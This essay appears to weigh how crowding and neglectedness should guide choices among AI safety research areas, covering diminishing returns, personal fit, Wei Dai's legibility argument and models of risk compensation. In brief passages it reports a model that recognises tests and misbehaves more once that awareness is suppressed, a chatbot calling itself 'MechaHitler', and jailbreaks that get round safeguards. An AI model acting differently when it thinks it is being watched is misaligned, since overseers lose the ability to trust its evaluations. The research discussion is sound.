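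The philosopher William MacAskill, whom saulius quotes in the comments, describes the whole pattern as an S-curve, using AI as an example. If nobody had ever thought about AI risk, the first people to take it seriously would not know what to do, and returns would rise while they worked it out. By 2020 the field had already done this early work, which MacAskill thought favoured AI over newer causes that might be just as important.

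In an invented example, progress on a problem follows an S-curve, with n people solving a fraction n² / (n² + 100²) of it. On this curve, 100 people solve half the problem.

| People already there | Added by the next person (percentage points of the problem) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.015 |

The next person does six times as much good in the group of 50 as in the group of five, whereas the logarithmic rule would predict a tenth as much. Crowding still matters in larger groups, since the next person in the group of 500 adds less than a fortieth of what they would add in the group of 50. Early increasing returns are therefore a reason to avoid scenarios with very few researchers, but not to prefer those with the most.

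A larger investment can change the answer for the smallest group. If 45 people joined the group of five at once, they would add about 0.44 points each on average, four times what one newcomer would add alone. Michael St. Jules suggested in a comment on saulius's post that people should measure neglectedness for an investment of the size they are considering. A grantmaker who can build a whole team could sensibly fund work on a scenario that an individual should avoid, and a movement that spreads people thinly over many new causes could leave each with too few people to get past the initial set-up work.

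### Replies in defence of diminishing returns

One commenter replied to sbehmer with several reasons to expect diminishing returns on average, especially in the causes effective altruists favour. Some drew on Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of varying difficulty and on studies of research productivity. Another was that cheap opportunities must run out. Someone may be able to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but spending a trillion dollars at that rate would save ten billion lives, more than the world's population. Work to reduce extinction risk has a similar limit, because the risk cannot fall below zero.

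These limits prove only that returns diminish eventually, and the correction depends on a stronger claim. If 500 people had cut a 10% risk by one percentage point, returns could stay constant until 5,000 people had cut it to zero. The commenter's point about the order in which options are taken is more useful for present decisions. Taking the best options first produces diminishing returns across the whole set, even if each option has increasing returns at first.

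The commenter also cited research on lobbying and campaign spending. Sbehmer replied that this research didn't show diminishing returns, because lobbying may work better on issues that get little public attention even if the second dollar spent on an issue does no less than the first. Finally, the commenter cited effective altruists' successes from looking for neglected causes. Sbehmer thought this would be very important evidence and asked for details.

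Another commenter defended neglectedness as a guide to information, since we can learn more from studying a subject nobody has examined than from another review of a familiar one. Sbehmer answered that a finding may be worth more in a crowded area, where many funders can act on it. For example, a large study that overturned the case for mass deworming could redirect a lot of money.

### The quality of the crowd

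*Against neglectedness* criticises the correction because Arepo worries that other people have chosen badly, so that a headcount overstates what they have achieved. Sbehmer has the opposite worry, that they may have chosen well. On a Wikipedia list of 76 UK animal charities, Arepo counted four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would consider by far the most important current problem in that area. Climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and those who campaign against it both add to the resources going to climate change, even if their efforts cancel out.

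The effect can be large. Suppose a field has 100 projects, and the second best is worth half as much as the best, the third best a third as much, and so on. If 50 people take the best projects in order, the best one left is worth 2% of the top project. If they choose at random, the best one left is worth about 69% on average, and after 90 random choices it is still worth about a quarter. Returns diminish in both cases, as a commenter on the essay noted, provided the newcomer can pick better than chance. But a newcomer with good judgement loses little by joining a large field that has chosen its projects carelessly.

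Sbehmer and Arepo can't both be right about the same group of people to the same degree. The crowding correction is strongest when people choose badly between causes, so that the number of people working on a cause doesn't track its merit, but choose well within causes, so that people take the best projects first. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, one participant said that people think about the two choices very differently and are more rational about one of them. Within AI safety, the strength of the correction depends on whether researchers are better at choosing a project than at choosing a scenario.

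Arepo also argues that a few people doing unusual things solve most problems. If so, personal fit could matter far more than crowding, and people should compare pairings of a person and a cause instead of causes alone. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference. Arepo accepts that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field when everything else is equal, but would give it less weight than even a brief look at the available work. Arepo objects that people skip that look and dismiss climate change, for instance, by saying that it isn't very neglected.

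### Importance and tractability alone

In March 2025, *tlevin's Quick takes* proposed dropping neglectedness and using importance times tractability, or "the IT framework". On this view, neglectedness may help someone scan thousands of possible causes, but it is only a rough clue to tractability. Including it means answering two hard questions instead of one: how much of a problem a 1% increase in effort would solve, and how much effort the problem already receives. It would often be easier to look at existing projects and ask whether one could improve on them.

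tlevin gives two examples of good opportunities in crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins by computer. In US politics, effective altruists found openings in polling and in testing campaign messages. Michael Dickens replied that "scientific research" is too broad a category, and Karthik Tadepalli that every neglected field is part of some field that isn't neglected. Linsefors and Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, make the same distinction in their title. Someone called calebp gave an example from AI: information security in the US government is not very neglected, while security standards for the data centres that train the most advanced models are.

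All this supports choosing a smaller unit of comparison, though that unit can also become crowded. Shulman says that people who focus on AI and biological risks pursue whole categories of work that the wider world isn't trying, and that this work has its own diminishing returns.

Whether the IT framework avoids the correction depends on what tractability means. tlevin wants people to judge it "at current margins", which makes it Kwa's absolute tractability, and that already includes neglectedness. In David Moss's malaria net example, judging whether more nets would help requires considering whether others already provide them. Someone who does this properly corrects for crowding without counting anyone or assuming a value for η. They can also notice wasted effort or increasing returns that a headcount would not reveal. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) argues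 that translating resources into marginal value is difficult because the curves differ in scale and shape. Judging marginal value directly avoids that step.

What others will do later is easier to overlook. Tadepalli imagined that many think tanks and funders already planned to run polls on AI safety. The polls would be important and tractable, but paying for them would change little because they would happen anyway. Benjamin Tereick framed this as "If I don't solve P, will someone else?", and tlevin conceded that the question seemed quite relevant.

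Crowding still matters because it affects how likely someone else is to do the same project. Suppose a newcomer has found a good project in a field with 100 equally attractive ones, and each of the 50 other people there will pick one at random. The chance that nobody else picks the newcomer's project is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. With 500 other people, it is less than 1%. If the larger field also had 1,000 projects, the chance would be 61% again. This fits Arepo's point, in reply to a critic of *Against neglectedness*, that a person is less replaceable in a field that is a third full than in one that is half full, even if the first has far more people. Replaceability therefore depends on the number of people per worthwhile project, not on headcount alone.

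*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) observes that many of the criticisms apply to informal uses of the framework. That is largely true of the IT proposal, since the formal ITN framework would give the same answer if every estimate were correct. In practice, the best way to estimate depends on how much the person knows about the options. Someone comparing two funded projects with known staff can usually judge them directly, but a student deciding which scenario to train for cannot inspect projects that don't exist yet. In 2014, 80,000 Hours gave this as a reason for relying on rough rules, saying that people invest now in resources they will use later, and that predicting their particular opportunities at that point may be much harder than reasoning about neglect.

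## The case for joining the most important scenario even when it is crowded

A student who can't yet inspect particular projects could train for the scenario that seems most important. tlevin gave roughly this advice in 2022, with personal fit as the main reason to go elsewhere. The advice can hold even if returns diminish, because the next researcher on a crowded scenario may add much less than earlier ones did and still do more good there than anywhere else they could work.

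### When importance varies more than crowdedness

If returns are logarithmic and tractability is equal, correcting for crowding means dividing each scenario's importance by its headcount. When importance varies a lot between scenarios and headcounts vary only a little, this seldom changes the ranking. The table shows four invented scenarios under two distributions of researchers.

| Importance | People, if headcounts vary little | Relative value of the next person | People, if headcounts vary a lot | Relative value of the next person |
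|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.15 | 200 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.30 |

Importance varies by a factor of 33 across scenarios. The most important scenario is still the best one to join when headcounts vary by a factor of 8, even after the full crowding correction, but it is the worst when they vary by a factor of 100.

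The overall spread doesn't settle every comparison, though, so someone choosing between the top two scenarios has to compare those two. If the scenario with an importance of 30 had 100 people in the first distribution instead of 200, its next researcher would be worth 0.30, more than the 0.25 for the most important scenario, even though headcounts would still vary by only a factor of 8.

The argument is strongest for choices between whole causes, where importance can differ by factors of thousands. It is weaker within AI safety, because many scenarios have similar stakes and differ in importance mainly through their probability. If someone gives the most likely scenario a 20% chance and ignores any below 1%, importance varies by at most a factor of 20 when the stakes are equal, but the number of people working on each scenario could easily vary by more.

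Estimates of importance are also less reliable than headcounts. Suppose someone judges scenario A to be five times as important as B, but thinks about half of this lead, on a logarithmic scale, is probably error. The corrected ratio is about 2.2. If A has ten times as many researchers, the next person to join B would do about 4.5 times as much good as the next to join A, instead of the twice as much implied by the original ratio.

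### The popularity of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how AI models work by examining their internal calculations. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, discussed who should join the field in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said the field had grown in five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds.

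The phrase "probably too popular relative to other alignment research" comes from Wiblin's written summary. Nanda himself said that people trying to allocate researchers efficiently should expect the field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He called it "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle so absorbing that technically minded people can't leave it alone. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas, and beginners can do experiments without much computing power. He thought interpretability researchers were better than most safety researchers at marketing their work, and that striking examples spread on social media without their caveats.

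These are mostly reasons the work is attractive or easy to start, and we can learn little from them about how much good it does. The model from sbehmer implies that a newcomer should defer to the crowd only as far as its choices reflect information about merit. If Nanda is right about what draws people in, the size of the interpretability crowd is fairly weak evidence for joining it, and the correction should apply almost in full.

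He still wanted more talented people to join. He thought that a much larger share of AI researchers should work on safety in all its areas, including interpretability, and that some people suit this work far better than the alternatives. He had given up hope of understanding models completely, but he was not sure that the expected value of entering the field had fallen much. He had once seen a low chance that it would be enormously important, and now saw a high chance that it would be moderately important.

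The value of the work can also rise while the field grows. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need for interpretability at Anthropic, partly because models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such changes doubled the value of solving the field's problems while its headcount grew by half, the next researcher would do a third more good than before, even under logarithmic returns. Lindsey doesn't estimate either change, so the field could now be more or less crowded relative to its importance than when it was judged too popular.

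### The job someone would otherwise take

Many people who enter AI safety would otherwise work on something unrelated. If the alternative is an ordinary software job, working in a crowded part of AI safety can easily be more valuable. Nanda suggested that interpretability's appeal does some good by attracting many people who would not otherwise work on safety, possibly including himself. He also thought that such a bias towards one field leads to a bad allocation of people.

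Joining the most important scenario can be much better than working outside AI safety and still be worse than joining a less crowded scenario. In the earlier example, the next researcher does 0.002 units of good on A, the crowded scenario, and 0.004 on B. If the same person would do 0.0001 units in a job outside AI safety, joining A is 20 times as good as staying out. But B is still twice as good as A however little good the outside job does, so a poor outside option is a reason to enter the field but not to choose A over B.

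It matters more when jobs on B are hard to get. Suppose someone must turn down an offer to work on A in order to try for a job on B, and would be left in the outside job for good if they failed. Trying is then worthwhile only if their chance of success is above about 49%. At a 30% chance, they should take the offer, although B would be better if they could be sure of getting it.

Nanda gave practical reasons to consider crowded subfields. A subfield's growth depends on how fast its teams can expand and how many newcomers its experienced researchers can supervise, as well as how many people want to join. He worried about people who would do solid work in interpretability but apply only to AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. If they fall slightly below the standard for control, AI safety may lose them altogether. He advised people to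 apply widely, even if they put most of their effort into the areas they consider neglected.

This advice avoids much of the dilemma in the example, because someone who can apply to both and choose afterwards loses only the time spent on an unsuccessful application to B. Starting in interpretability can also help people move into other subfields. Nanda thought that people struggling to enter any part of the field might benefit from learning some interpretability, because they would gain technical skills. Cody Rushing, whom he had supervised, later worked full time on control at the nonprofit Redwood Research. For someone likely to make such a move, crowding in their first subfield matters less than crowding in the one where they will spend most of their career.

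The limits on hiring and supervision also weaken the outside-option argument, because a newcomer may take a place that someone else would have filled. Suppose the runner-up for a post on A would have been 80% as productive and now takes the outside job instead. The newcomer then adds 0.0004 units by joining, about a fifth of the 0.0019 they would add by filling a post that would otherwise stay empty. The gain could be much larger if the runner-up finds a place on B. The value of joining therefore depends on what the rejected applicant would do as well as on the newcomer's own alternative.

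### Personal fit

Nanda objected to the crowding correction mainly because he thought safety researchers often give neglectedness too much weight and overestimate how easily people can move between subfields. He thought he would be much less effective elsewhere, even ignoring what he had already learned about interpretability. Quick feedback from experiments motivates him, and he finds the problems beautiful.

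Wiblin was sceptical. He could see why someone might suit microeconomics and not macroeconomics, but he found it less intuitive that someone could be excellent at interpretability and poor at control or scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check). He asked whether people of 19 or 20 differ much in their suitability for these areas.

Nanda said he had no data from randomised trials. His impression, based partly on the people he had supervised (about 50 by then), was that "the tails are heavy and long", meaning that a few researchers are far better than the merely good ones. Heavy tails matter for hiring, but they don't by themselves show that anyone should join a crowded area. If a researcher is ten times as productive as their peers in every subfield, the value of every option is multiplied by ten and the ranking stays the same.

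A person's productivity advantage in a crowded area can outweigh the crowding if it is large enough. Under logarithmic returns, someone has to be more than twice as productive on A as on B to do more good there. The required advantage depends on how steeply returns fall, as the table shows for this case and for two equally important subfields.

| η | Advantage needed to prefer A to B | Advantage needed to prefer an equally important subfield with ten times as many people |
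|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.70 | 1 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

An advantage of 0.5 times means that someone half as productive on A as on B would do about equal good on either.

Suppose a researcher is ten times as productive as a typical person in interpretability. If they would also be ten times as productive as a typical person in control, their fit gives them no reason to prefer interpretability. If only half of the advantage carries over, on a logarithmic scale, they would be about 3.2 times as productive as a typical person in control. They would then be about 3.2 times as productive in interpretability as in control, assuming typical researchers do equally well in both. That difference would be enough to choose A over B at every η in the table. But if returns are logarithmic, it would not justify joining an equally important subfield that is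 ten times as crowded.

Nanda thinks that how well a person's success carries over to another area depends on what makes them excellent. Someone driven, clever and flexible could probably succeed in most areas. A talent for careful experiments is useful in both interpretability and control, but less so in much of machine learning. Other people are strongly motivated by interpretability in particular and could make themselves do ordinary machine learning, but with much less enthusiasm. Only people in this last group have a strong reason to stay in interpretability, and Rushing's move to control suggests that some people who do well in interpretability aren't in that group.

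By December 2025, Nanda's team was putting more weight on how well these skills transfer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that interpretability researchers' skills and tools transfer well to important and neglected problems outside the field's traditional work. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it was good at recognising that it was in a test. When researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The work used interpretability skills to repair a test rather than to explain the model.

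This fits the July interview better than it first appears to, because someone who is hard to move from interpretability to an unrelated subfield may be easy to move to a neglected problem that uses the same skills. But it does weaken personal fit as a reason to stay in the most crowded part of interpretability. Nanda and colleagues account for crowding there too, advising researchers to look for less explored settings. They say it is much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by working on sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable components. The team had cut back its work on that technique because its usefulness did not seem to justify the effort going into it.

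Other researchers disagree about which part of the field has too many people. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the shift towards practical work, defends the original goal of fully understanding neural networks on the grounds that such knowledge is more likely to remain useful as AI changes. Its case rests on the size of the payoff, which is a reason to pursue the goal even if success is unlikely. Nanda also wanted some people to keep pursuing it and objected only to how much of the field was doing so. Two people could therefore agree that the goal is important but disagree about whether the next researcher should work on it.

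### Finding out about one's own fit

Few newcomers know how their productivity would differ between subfields. Nanda thought people were very bad at judging which areas suit them, and recommended trying more than one. He warned that someone can easily learn only about interpretability, conclude that it is wonderful and never look at anything else. If they have tried nothing comparable, doing well in interpretability is weak evidence that they have a special aptitude for it.

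Even a fair attempt at two subfields may mislead a newcomer about which suits them better. Interpretability has better tutorials and beginners need few resources to start, so a newcomer may progress faster there in the first few weeks for reasons unrelated to long-term fit. Comparing how quickly they progress in each subfield with equally good supervision would be more informative, though harder to arrange. Short trials also reveal more about enjoyment and basic competence than about whether someone will be among the few exceptional researchers.

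For a similar reason, Nanda's own career is hard to interpret as evidence. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked how he had achieved so much so early, and Nanda said it was mostly luck, including being in the right place at the right time. He entered interpretability when very few people worked on it. Someone equally talented who joined now would find the field much more crowded, so we can't tell from his record how much he benefited from good fit and how much from arriving early.

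Nanda said that someone who is "kind of indifferent" between subfields should probably go to a more neglected one, which agrees with the crowding correction. Better fit is then a reason to join a more crowded subfield only if it outweighs the difference in crowding.

### A preferred method and a choice of scenario

Interpretability is a method, so it has no probability or stakes of its own, and the advice about it applies only partly to choosing between scenarios. Researchers use it to look for hidden goals in a model, which matters for takeover by a misaligned system. They also use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful, such as a biological weapon. Techniques for finding hidden goals might also expose a model secretly trained to help a small group seize power.

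Counting every interpretability researcher as working on misaligned takeover would therefore overstate how crowded that scenario is and understate the effort going into the others. Someone could also take a method that many researchers already use and apply it to a scenario that few of them study, such as a seizure of power. Some of the techniques they need would already exist.

Nanda's reasons for his own good fit, such as quick feedback and the appeal of looking inside models, are about the method. Researchers who change scenario but keep their method may lose little productivity, whereas moving from interpretability to law or policy could mean starting again. If the loss is only 20%, someone working on A is 1.25 times as productive as they would be on B, which is not enough to offset B's twofold lead. Personal fit is therefore a better reason to stay with a crowded method than with a crowded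 scenario, at least when the method works on both scenarios.

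## The case that extra work on well-recognised problems can do harm

With diminishing returns, one more researcher does less good, but still some. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some safety research may do harm, even if the problem is important and the research succeeds.

A problem is legible if company leaders and government policymakers understand it, and illegible if they find it obscure or have a blind spot about it. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem looks unsolved, and policymakers are unlikely to allow it. They may well go ahead while an illegible problem is unsolved, because they don't know that anything is wrong. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, so human-level or superhuman AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. Dai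 compares work on legible problems to research that makes AI more capable, which also brings deployment forward.

Dai's clearest examples of legible problems would delay a release at most companies, such as a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. The illegible problems that concern Dai are mostly philosophical, such as how an AI should reason about ethics when people haven't settled what is right, and whether the power AI gives people would corrupt their values.

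If the argument is right, explaining an illegible problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait for a solution. Dai thinks it is also better than working on the problem directly, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. But once a problem is legible, direct work on it can become harmful if other problems are still illegible. Dai therefore wants organisations to be ready to change direction when that happens.

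### Harm from success

Crowding lowers marginal value because researchers' work overlaps and opportunities get used up, whereas Dai's concern is about what happens after the research succeeds. His concern applies as much to a lone researcher on a legible problem as to one of five hundred. Working on a more important problem does not necessarily help, because leaders have a stronger reason to delay deployment over a more serious problem, and solving it then removes a bigger obstacle to deployment.

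Crowding limits this kind of harm. If 500 people already work on a legible problem, one more brings the solution, and therefore deployment, forward only slightly. A crowding correction multiplies the value of joining by a fraction, which shrinks a positive or negative value without changing its sign.

Dai thinks problems that leaders can't see are also more likely to escape researchers and funders, so they tend to be neglected. A small headcount would then be a sign that extra work on a problem won't hasten deployment, but only a rough one, because legibility depends on the audience. In Dai's view, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI, a problem that is highly legible to MIRI but not to policymakers or the public. Many safety researchers can work on such a scenario while it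 remains illegible to the people who decide on deployment. Crowding would then be a reason not to join them, even though Dai's argument wouldn't apply.

Researchers may also neglect a problem because it doesn't matter much. One commenter suspected this was true of many neglected alignment problems, and asked which of the philosophical ones couldn't wait until people had built an AI that lets them correct it. Dai had left examples of illegible problems out of the original post, expecting that most readers wouldn't understand them or would dismiss them as unreal, but later published a list. Such problems are hard to explain, which also makes it hard for a newcomer to tell an overlooked danger from an unimportant puzzle.

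### Earlier versions

Dai suspected that someone had already made the argument, and Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) make a similar one in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. They describe a "dangerous valley" between low and high safety. A developer won't deploy a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and deploying a very safe one does little harm. A system in between is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it, but not safe enough for society, which would bear most of the harm from a disaster. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes the same point.

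Suppose a developer will accept a 10% risk of catastrophe, while society should accept no more than 1%. If research cuts the risk from 30% to 8%, the developer deploys the system, and the actual risk rises from zero to 8%. Further research that cuts it from 8% to 0.5% is very valuable. One more researcher could therefore do harm when the risk is just above the developer's limit and a lot of good when it is just below, even though the field is almost the same size in both cases.

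The developer in the valley understands the risk and takes it anyway, whereas Dai's decision-makers don't know about the risk that remains. Guest and colleagues treat this lack of awareness as a separate problem, a false sense of security. In one of their hypothetical cases, developers train a model not to give advice on using viruses for bioterrorism, and decision-makers don't realise that it still gives advice on other pathogens. The two problems need different remedies, because a regulator that can refuse a licence could keep a developer out of the valley but would miss an illegible problem unless someone explained it.

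Guest and colleagues also suggest that leaving a visible problem unsolved can be useful. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, misbehaved openly in 2023, and Microsoft could apparently have made this less blatant with existing techniques. The episode made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm, so it may have been good for the world. Guest and colleagues still expect that public funding for alignment can be highly beneficial if funders take precautions against its possible harms.

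### Legible problems as prerequisites

Microsoft could have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Dai takes his defence as the main counterargument, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning present models, before a less legible one, such as aligning models whose work people can't easily judge.

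Christiano thinks researchers will struggle to make progress on the harder problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components as RLHF. Building the simple version also shows where it fails, which persuades other researchers better than speculation does. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and how promising the more ambitious proposals are, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

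Christiano also doubts that leaving simple problems unsolved would gain much useful time. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems much closer to being dangerous, so a month of delay now is worth less than a month later. He thinks companies that run into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF or something cruder at that point, without looking for a deeper solution. His "wild guess" is that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

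Others think the harm was much greater. A commenter credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which they thought had sped up AI development as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and that people would soon have discovered how good language models were anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to this kind of defence because a small advance early in a period of rapid growth can have large effects later, and many researchers could make the same excuse.

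If a hundred researchers each brought powerful AI forward by three days, together they would bring it forward by ten months. But they would also produce a hundred times the benefits of one researcher, so the total doesn't by itself show that any of them shouldn't have done the work. Conjecture's stronger point is that early advances may compound, in which case a few days is an underestimate.

Another commenter had a different worry about RLHF, that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. This would be a reason to avoid particular techniques even if they did not affect the deployment date.

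### Partly legible problems

Dai treats legibility as all or nothing for simplicity, but acknowledges that it is a matter of degree. A commenter pointed out that trying to solve a partly legible problem is probably a good way to make it more legible. Negative results may do this particularly well. If researchers test defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and attackers keep beating them, the work strengthens the case for caution without solving the problem. Such research could delay deployment even though its subject is thoroughly legible.

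Legibility also tends to make a problem easier to work on. In comparing legible and illegible problems, Dai assumes they are equally tractable. But a commenter argued that the best time to work on a dangerous problem may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments. If they can make ten times as much progress at that stage, avoiding the problem could do more harm than the lost time does.

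Two researchers who accept Dai's reasoning could still choose different projects, because they may disagree about what leaders already understand and will notice without help. One commenter thought that many researchers working on present-day AI systems already choose problems that companies aren't yet dealing with but will recognise by the time they need the solutions. For these researchers, persuading leaders is less urgent than having the solutions ready. Dai is less confident that leaders will recognise the philosophical problems in time.

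### What companies would have to do

The most common objection is that unsolved legible problems may not stop anyone from deploying AI systems. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

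Dai answered by narrowing the claim from legible problems to "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", meaning ones that would delay it. The argument then holds, but it applies to fewer problems. For example, a commenter doubted that Anthropic would slow down because of flaws in its model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. If that is right, better work on the spec could reduce the risk of takeover without bringing deployment forward. The objection also weakens Dai's alternative, because if leaders ignore problems they understand, explaining a new one to them is much less useful than solving it.

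Leaders might also want to stop but keep going. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In their model of two firms, the race always ends at a limited level of technology if the firms' profits and risks are common knowledge, both are known to be rational, and each sees immediately when the other stops. If each firm finds out very slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until a disaster happens. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that with enough competitors, firms race even when winning has negative expected value. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also cause delay, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experience. These are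 theoretical models, so we can't use them to judge how cautious any actual company is.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) shows how much depends on that caution. In its model, a developer chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the new AI, and values catastrophe at zero. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. The table sets k to 1 and compares a developer that always gains from more capability with one that gains nothing beyond C = 3.

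| Safety work (S) | Survival if more capability always helps | Survival if gains stop at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

At first, safety work leads the developer to build something dangerous, which makes survival less likely. Once the developer has all the capability it wants, more safety work makes the system safer. The developer in this model sees the risk accurately. If there were also an illegible danger that grew with capability, each increase in C would do further harm that the table doesn't include.

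Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reaches a similar result for competing companies. The group suggests that safety improvements may help most when companies aren't safety-conscious, because such companies already run their systems at full performance and have no caution left to give up. But it thinks an improvement is very unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because this happens in its model only under restrictive assumptions. Trammell considers such an increase a serious possibility. A commenter on his post saw little "meaningful restraint" by AI developers in 2024 and thought there might never be much. Trammell agreed that there was little at the time but thought there was a good chance of more later, as systems come to offer enormous benefits at great risk.

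Whether solving a legible problem sooner does harm depends on how likely leaders are to delay deployment until it is solved. Suppose a team can solve the problem this year, and someone else would otherwise solve it next year. If leaders would wait for a solution, the team brings deployment forward by a year, and people working on illegible problems lose a year in which they would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If leaders would deploy this year regardless, the team removes a 10-point risk. The team then does harm on balance only if the chance that leaders would wait is above 77%. That threshold would be 50% if the lost year would have cut the risk by 10 points, and 95% if it would have cut the risk by half a point.

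The value of the lost year depends on how people would use it. If illegible problems are as neglected as Dai expects, an extra year would add only a few person-years of work on them. By Dai's reasoning, companies would also probably ignore any solution while the problem stayed obscure. The year would be worth much more if people spent it explaining these problems to the leaders who decide on deployment.

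## How fast returns to extra researchers fall

Much of the disagreement about crowding is about η, which sets how steeply marginal value falls as a problem gets more crowded. In the running example, the next researcher should join scenario A if η is below about 0.70 and scenario B if it is above. There appears to be no published measurement of η for AI safety research. The evidence comes from economics, studies of science and the experience of philanthropists, and most of it needs converting before it can be compared with 0.70.

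Returns to an extra researcher fall as the accumulated work of the past uses up the easier discoveries, and as more people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Economists usually estimate these two effects separately, but a newcomer to a crowded scenario faces both.

### Using up the easier discoveries

The best-known evidence on the first effect comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

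The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind this rose 18-fold, so each researcher produced about an eighteenth as much growth at the end of the period as at the start. Depending on how broadly the relevant research is counted, the fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

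These figures are not values of η, but the model behind them implies some. In that model,

growth rate of A = k × S / A^β

where A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If R is all the research done so far, A ends up roughly proportional to R^(1/β). One more unit of research then adds an amount proportional to R^(1/β − 1), so η is 1 − 1/β.

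| Technology | β | η for absolute gains |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | −4 |
| US productivity | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.78 to 0.86 |

The US figure is almost exactly where A and B tie. The chip figure is negative because each researcher now adds far more transistors per chip than a researcher did in 1971, even though each adds less in percentage terms.

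### Percentages and absolute gains

The main objection to using this research to choose a career is that it measures proportional growth, whereas someone deciding where to work wants to know how much good they would add. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

The choice matters a great deal. In their model, each doubling of total research improves a given technology by the same percentage, so if the good done depends on percentage improvements, η is 1 for every row of the table, including chips.

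*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate, uses corn to illustrate the problem. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to around 150. Each year's research added as much corn as the last, so η would be zero if measured in bushels. But the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%, which looks like declining research productivity.

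The corn figure in the table is much higher because Bloom and colleagues count only research aimed at raising a crop's yields, and that research grew quickly. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, it grew between 6-fold and 24-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop, while yields grew by about 1.5% a year. At that rate the annual gain in bushels rose by a factor of about 1.8, so each unit of research added between a third and a thirteenth as many bushels as before. Returns to crop research therefore fell in absolute terms too, if these are the right researchers to count.

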